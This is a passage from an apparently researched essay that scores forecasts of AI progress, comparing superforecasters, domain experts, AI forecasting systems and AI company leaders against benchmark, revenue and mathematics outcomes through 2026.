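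By Christiano's scoring, Yudkowsky would gain "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI system won, since he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. If the scoring is taken literally, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less, because the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

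Other people were less doubtful. One commenter said 30%, and another reported betting the price on a new play-money market down from 58% to 40%. A third believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, but Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. The tournament's domain experts gave 8.6%, close to his figure.

A gold medal also depends on which problems the organisers choose. Epoch AI found that the five problems the systems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If the fifth problem had been harder, both systems might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked reasonable. Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problems would change his mind less. Benchmark scores based on thousands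 of questions depend much less on which questions are chosen.

### Experts were also more optimistic about hydrogen

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

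The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some of the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

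In both fields, then, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. People who are enthusiastic about a technology are more likely to work on it, which could explain the specialists' higher expectations even if they know no more than the generalists about how fast it will improve. Planners who underestimate the cost of their own projects make a similar mistake.

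The AI and climate specialists were mostly different people, though, so errors about hydrogen don't show that the AI specialists were merely lucky. The best test would be AI questions on which progress was disappointing, because specialists with real insight should have given lower forecasts on those. Steinhardt's contest had one such question, on altered images, but no separate group of specialists answered it. AI forecasts haven't always been too cautious. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that users expected more progress than occurred.

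### How simple algorithms did on AI

Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these algorithms, which weakens the result as further evidence that formulas beat judgment. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, whereas AI benchmark scores were changing quickly. The institute reports the algorithms' accuracy only for all the questions together, so readers have to infer their record on AI from other evidence.

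The no-change algorithm must have done badly. On MATH, for example, both groups' final forecasts were well above Minerva's 50% but below the actual score, so predicting 50% would have been even further off. On the Olympiad, predicting no change means assigning gold a probability of zero, which results in the worst possible Brier score, 1, and an infinite logarithmic score.

Trend extrapolation is harder to judge because some benchmarks had too few past results to establish a trend. By mid-2022 MMLU had about two years of results, and extending them to June 2023 gives a score within 5 points of the actual one, about as close as Steinhardt's forecast and far closer than Hypermind's. MATH had in effect two results, 6.9% and 50.3%. A line through them overshoots the 2023 score by more than 15 points, a larger error than any human forecast in the table, and would have passed 100% by the end of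 that year. Steinhardt avoided this error by checking how progress on other benchmarks had slowed. Christiano noted that the Olympiad had almost no trend to extend.

So the formula worked only where there was a steady record. Sudden jumps like Minerva's also surprised the human forecasters the most.

### Who the domain experts were

The tournament's "domain experts" in AI were specialists in the subject, but not necessarily insiders at an AI company. Two analysts had sorted applicants by their publications and work history, so a professor who studied AI policy could have qualified without seeing an unreleased model. The results therefore don't show whether AI company staff forecast better than outsiders.

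At least one participant had inside information. They later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The tournament therefore left out the kind of forecast that would measure an insider's advantage.

The group of AI experts was also small. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that only five to nine of them answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If about as many answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have noticeably changed the experts' average.

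The specialists weren't a random sample of their field either. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed out that about 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement takes the risks of advanced AI unusually seriously. Readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the idea that AI would soon change the world.

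### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers hoped that results on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero.

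The short-run scores don't help us choose between the two sides' views on extinction, though one side may still be more likely to be right. One reason is that people who disagreed about the distant future often agreed about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. Suppose a worried forecaster and an unworried one both give an Olympiad gold medal a 10% chance. When an AI system wins it, both lose the same number of points, so the result doesn't help us tell which of them is right about 2100.

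Karger and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely ever to be embarrassed by the result. Long-run estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people gave answers about a million times lower when asked for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but their answers also depended on wording. Hadshar reports that they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, which used a more demanding definition based on replacing human labour, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070.

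The surprises about AI progress still matter indirectly for estimates of long-run risk. Superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction risk if told that AGI would arrive by 2070, so someone who now expects AGI much sooner because of the benchmark results should raise their estimate too. Quadrupling the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate gives about 1.5%, half the experts' figure, so the speed of progress explains only part of the disagreement.

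The same problem affects most forecasts of advanced AI. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's calibration. They add that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data about when AGI will arrive.

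The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered. The experts will score about 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters if he does, and about 0.1 bits worse if he doesn't.

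## Expert panels and AI forecasting systems, 2025 and 2026

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave their final answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters in two newer projects could draw on much more experience with language models. The website AI Digest ran a survey about what AI would do in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts who answer new questions every month. AI systems now make forecasts too, and on many short-range questions they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

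### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

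They forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
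| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, but they looked only a year ahead, and some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%. Cotra, who finished third, had registered her forecasts about a week before the announcement.

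The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents didn't extend the trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Others expected companies not to report high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. This inside-view argument about the companies' incentives was reasonable, but it made the forecasts worse.

People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who gave later dates. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run view to trust. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that some people expect advanced AI to arrive late because they think benchmarks miss much of what matters, not because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly.

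The respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. So people who were unusually optimistic about AI still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

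Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as 50% forecasts would have scored, though three questions are too few to show much.

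### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's members as the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult. The experts in the first three monthly surveys, or waves, were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 a year for taking part, and there are prizes for accuracy.

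Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on the panel across 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers found no sign that AI industry members expected faster progress than economists or academics.

That result is weak evidence about the views of staff at the leading laboratories. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry average could hide a distinctive view among them. Staff of the leading laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues compensated by giving more weight to the laboratory staff who answered, but weighting can't show what those who declined would have said.

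Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69% of the forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

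All these groups expected human-level AI much later than the heads of the AI companies, several of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel still predicted it for 2050, and the superforecasters for 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's definition differs in requiring AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but this can hardly explain a gap of two decades.

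### A question about votes

In its first report, the panel's team wrongly described a figure that it used to help support the contrast with company leaders. Panellists had read three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to this scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

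titotal, the critic of AI 2027's timeline model, explained why this matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 16% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote is 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%. An average answer of 23% could therefore come from people who think rapid progress is less likely than that. It could also come from people who misread the question and gave their own probability, as one superforecaster admitted he had done.

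The team corrected the report to describe 23% as the expected share of the panel. It defended the question by arguing that a vote can be scored in 2030, while people may still disagree about which scenario came true. It also pointed out that other evidence supported its main findings. That is fair, but nobody can now tell how many people answered which question. titotal suggested asking for each expert's own probability first and for the expected vote separately.

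Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose, and may have taken that scenario as a sign of what the organisers considered normal. If so, the question could have pushed forecasts up.

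### How the panel's forecasts have done

Few of the panel's questions have closed, but AI has already exceeded several of the panel's long-range forecasts. In summer 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was about 19%, the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score reached 94% in September 2026. At least three-quarters of the experts had expected a lower score even in 2030.

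The panel made a similar mistake with the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and the experts' forecast for 2026 meant solving about two. The 19-point gap was therefore only about three problems, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33% five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

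Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had passed a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

Todd, who is on the panel, expected more progress than most members did, but he forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. He says his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the new trend and the old one. Cotra did much the same when she forecast METR's time horizon. Adjusting a forecast partway towards a longer record is usually good practice, as with Kahneman and Tversky's book sales, but it works badly when the process has changed. The recent trend was the better guide for both Todd and Cotra.

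### Eight-hour tasks

In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizons. It asked when a system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours.

| | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year an 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
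|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen around September 2027, and at the faster rate since 2023, in early 2027. So even the slower trend gives a date somewhat earlier than the superforecasters' and more than two years earlier than the experts'.

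The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Growing from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes about the same number of doublings, but the experts expected it to take at least three more years. They seem to have expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow sharply. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, and some panellists may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. But they would have needed a good reason to expect growth to slow that much in 2027.

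On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already close to what the panel expected by December. Some of Anthropic's staff had been using the model for weeks, so a laboratory insider should have had an advantage on this sort of question.

The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, which reverses the pattern of the 2022 tournament. They also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by more. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower, so much of their increase narrowed the gap between the two groups.

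### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast was a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

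An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium problems, in November 2026. Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium problem to September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Although the 60% forecast for 2040 looks reasonable, the breakthrough came barely a year after the survey, well within a period to which the median expert had given a 10% chance. Other groups also expected a much longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Metaculus (2024) asked a stricter question, which required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. As late as June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035.

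The panel also had to forecast how the question would be resolved. It resolves yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If AI only assisted, at least three of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have made it without AI. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and the prize for the Poincaré conjecture took more than seven. If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for a prize, the answer for 2027 will be no, despite two solutions in 2026, and even 2030 is uncertain. The question's wording doesn't mention a prize, however, so an earlier statement from the Clay Institute might be enough.

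Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the panel's first report, noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If 2027 counts as a no, he will score better than the median expert because of careful reading rather than insight into AI. His later forecasts were higher than the median because he expected AI to get much better at mathematics. The rule also makes the panel's 10% hard to interpret, since some members gave low answers for the same reason and others apparently ignored it.

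### Base rates and a company's statement

Many panellists with low forecasts relied on a base rate: only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Adding up the years each problem had remained unsolved since 2000 gives a total of about 150, with one solution. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the other six by the end of 2030 is about 19%, almost the same as the experts' median. This rate is based on people working without AI, so it doesn't account for AI's progress.

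Mayland counted from when mathematicians first posed the problems, about a century ago on average, which makes success look much rarer. But the Clay Institute chose these problems because nobody had solved them, so the years before 2000 could not have included a success and shouldn't count.

Panellists with high forecasts gave more weight to recent progress in AI. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland called this the biggest influence on his forecast, although he had to decide whether to take it seriously. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. In this case, the causal evidence was more useful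 than the base rate, even though it included a claim from an insider with an obvious interest in promoting his company.

People who knew a lot about AI could still forecast badly. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Cotra listed five things AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and she expected to be right about four. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

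### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems are a new kind of detached forecaster. Cassi AI, one of the most accurate, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to produce the final probability. This falls between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction, because the procedure is the same every time but nobody has written down a rule for how the language models weigh the evidence, and they may give a different answer when asked again. Pooling several models should remove some of that inconsistency, and inconsistency was a large part of why clinicians did worse than formulas.

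The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasting systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

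"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. If the true accuracy were equal, a gap at least as large as Cassi's would occur about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were about 0.15, which is weaker support for parity.

The superforecasters' predictions were also two years old. The institute had last collected them in 2024, so the superforecasters and the newest systems had answered different questions. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating.

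Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. In an earlier ForecastBench test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The *Financial Times* tested another system on decisions about US interest rates and found that it did about as well as the market, on which it relied heavily. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions. A system that only repeats market prices would still be useful for a quick answer, but it would be of little use where no market exists.

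### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same months, so the bots aren't compared with an old human baseline. The table shows how a team of the best bots did against a team of professionals. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
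|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's professionals beat language models by a large margin. That was roughly true until mid-2025, but not in the spring or summer tournament of 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that a gap at least as large as the summer one would be very likely even if the two teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, and Metaculus put the bot team's true score that season between −4.9 and 2.4, so either side could still have a modest advantage.

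The best individual forecasters were still human. In summer, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Robert de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. It is less clear whether they can answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. These are hard to score because only one of the possible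 election results happens.

### Can AI systems forecast AI?

There is little evidence so far on how well AI systems forecast AI itself. Metaculus includes AI among FutureEval's subjects, but the scores above combine it with health, geopolitics and other subjects. The questions also close quickly. Those in the spring tournament were about events between January and May 2026, so the scores don't measure how well a bot would predict AI capabilities in 2030.

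Forecasting AI may be harder for these systems than forecasting interest rates, because there is often no good market price to copy and their training data always predate the latest models. A search tool can supply the newest benchmark scores, but the system must still rely on either the recent trend or the longer one, and several of the best-informed people chose the wrong one in 2025.

LEAP's questions would make a useful test of AI forecasting systems, since their rules are fixed in advance and hundreds of specialists and superforecasters have already answered them. The AI systems would have to answer new questions at the same time as the panel, because a current model may already have learned the results of the old ones from its training data.

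## Dated predictions by laboratory leaders and by sceptics

The heads of AI companies rarely join forecasting panels, but they often make predictions in interviews, essays and submissions to governments. Several of the dates they gave have passed, so outsiders can now check those predictions. Sceptics have also made dated predictions, though fewer of their dates have passed.

The table below includes only public predictions with a date and a checkable outcome. This excludes some well-known remarks. For example, the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that the AI bubble might burst in 2026, but didn't say what would count as bursting.

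Most of the wording in the table comes from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest of her yearly collections. The entries for Sam Altman and Yann LeCun are short paraphrases from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and they may omit hedges in the original statements. Under the strict verdict, a prediction is correct only if it came true in the ordinary sense of its words and by its deadline, with evidence from someone other than the predictor. Under the lenient verdict, the prediction can be judged by any scope and measure that its words allow.

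| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratories** | | | | | |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About half of the code at Anthropic, less elsewhere | Wrong | Arguable |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Some of the required abilities exist | Open | Open |
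| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (paraphrase) | End of 2025 | Some programmers handed all their coding to agents | Wrong | Right |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met | Unconfirmed | Right |
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Better than people at some tasks, worse at others | Wrong | Wrong |
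| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | Not yet due | Open | Open |
| **Sceptics** | | | | | |
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | After one puzzle falls, "something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved" | 2025 | AI improved more than she expected | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a list of tasks | End of 2025 | Perhaps one solved | Right | Right |
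| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Household robots will be "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Open | Open |
| Yann LeCun, Meta, 2024 | Human-level AI is a decade away (paraphrase) | About 2034 | Not yet due | Open | Open |
| Daniel Jeffries, 2025 | AI "will not be doing any job a human can do" | 2027 | Not yet due | Open | Open |
| Taylor G. Lunt, 2025 | AI "will not substantially speed up software development projects" | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Open | Open |

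On the strict reading, three of the six laboratory predictions failed and none has clearly succeeded. One of the sceptics' predictions succeeded and one failed. LeCun is both a laboratory leader and a sceptic, since he was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his prediction.

The comparison slightly favours the sceptics. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, predicted that something wouldn't happen within a year, and most things don't. Suppose an AI system first manages some task in 2035, and two forecasters who don't know that date make a prediction every January from 2026 until then. The one who always says it won't happen that year will be right nine times out of ten, while the one who always says it will happen will be right once.

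Taylor's own sceptical prediction was the one that failed. In 2023 she chose a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two doubled words and two tripled ones. She thought AI might solve it by 2025, but probably not every similar puzzle that people find easy. She later wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason at length.

### Amodei's prediction about code

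On 10 March 2025 the president of the Council on Foreign Relations asked Dario Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

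He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's, and in that sense the prediction was badly wrong. Six months later The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be very different for the prediction to have been right.

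Amodei interpreted his prediction more narrowly. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

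Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would understand the prediction that way. An Anthropic employee had also given the 90% figure at a conference. If Redwood's estimate is right, two insiders overstated how much of their own company's code AI was writing at the time.

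Redwood also tried to score Amodei's missed prediction. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, which might mean a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of it taking longer. A rival who gave 75% to it taking longer would have beaten Amodei by log₂(0.75 / 0.35), or 1.1 bits, on the logarithmic score. Yudkowsky gained about as much over Christiano when an AI system won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so Amodei's loss was clear but not disgraceful.

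According to VibeCodeHQ's summary of an Anthropic paper, the share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 it was above 80%. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic then told investors Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

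Anthropic therefore seems to have passed 90% 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, three to four times the wait he implied. The May and September figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Redwood, Amodei's critic, had expected 9 to 15 months, which may also have been slightly too short.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much of the work it does. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" only 26% of the company's AI research and development, made in the same month that Claude wrote over 90% of the code. METR (2026) suggests two reasons why more code need not mean much more research. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and it may produce a lot of low-value code that nobody would otherwise have written.

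### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's other dated prediction concerns "powerful AI", which Amodei (2026) defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks.

Anthropic gave three versions of the forecast in March 2025. On its website, it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". In its formal submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025), it wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The website's forecast will be wrong if they don't exist by the spring of 2027, but the submission's will still be hard to prove wrong because it gives only a date by which they "could" emerge. At the Council on Foreign Relations that month, Amodei gave a timeline of two, three or maybe four years and said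 he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI systems kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer". That points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so in fifteen months the forecast had moved to about a year later than the website's date.

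Even in 2027, people may disagree about whether Amodei's prediction came true. AI systems have proved famous theorems, and the best can do some software tasks that take a person a week, so they arguably meet parts of his definition. But the definition also requires them to write extremely good novels and to be more skilled than the most capable humans at everything people do on a computer. A lenient judge might accept mathematics, programming and a few sciences as enough.

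### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern is the laboratories' best forecasting result so far. Altman announced it in October 2025 and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI said it had succeeded in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. It used "intern" to mean AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

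OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Some of the figures OpenAI published measure only how much its researchers use AI, and heavy use doesn't show that agents can complete tasks that take several days. For example, Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that agents were working 3.1 workdays for each human workday, up from less than one in June.

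OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave a better measure. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They presumably did worse on tasks that would take several days. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes no success rate, so it's impossible to say whether 46% is good enough.

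A goal is also not quite a forecast, because a company can move people and computing power towards it as the deadline approaches. Altman couldn't do that for his prediction about agents in the workforce, which depended on what other employers did.

### Why these records are hard to score

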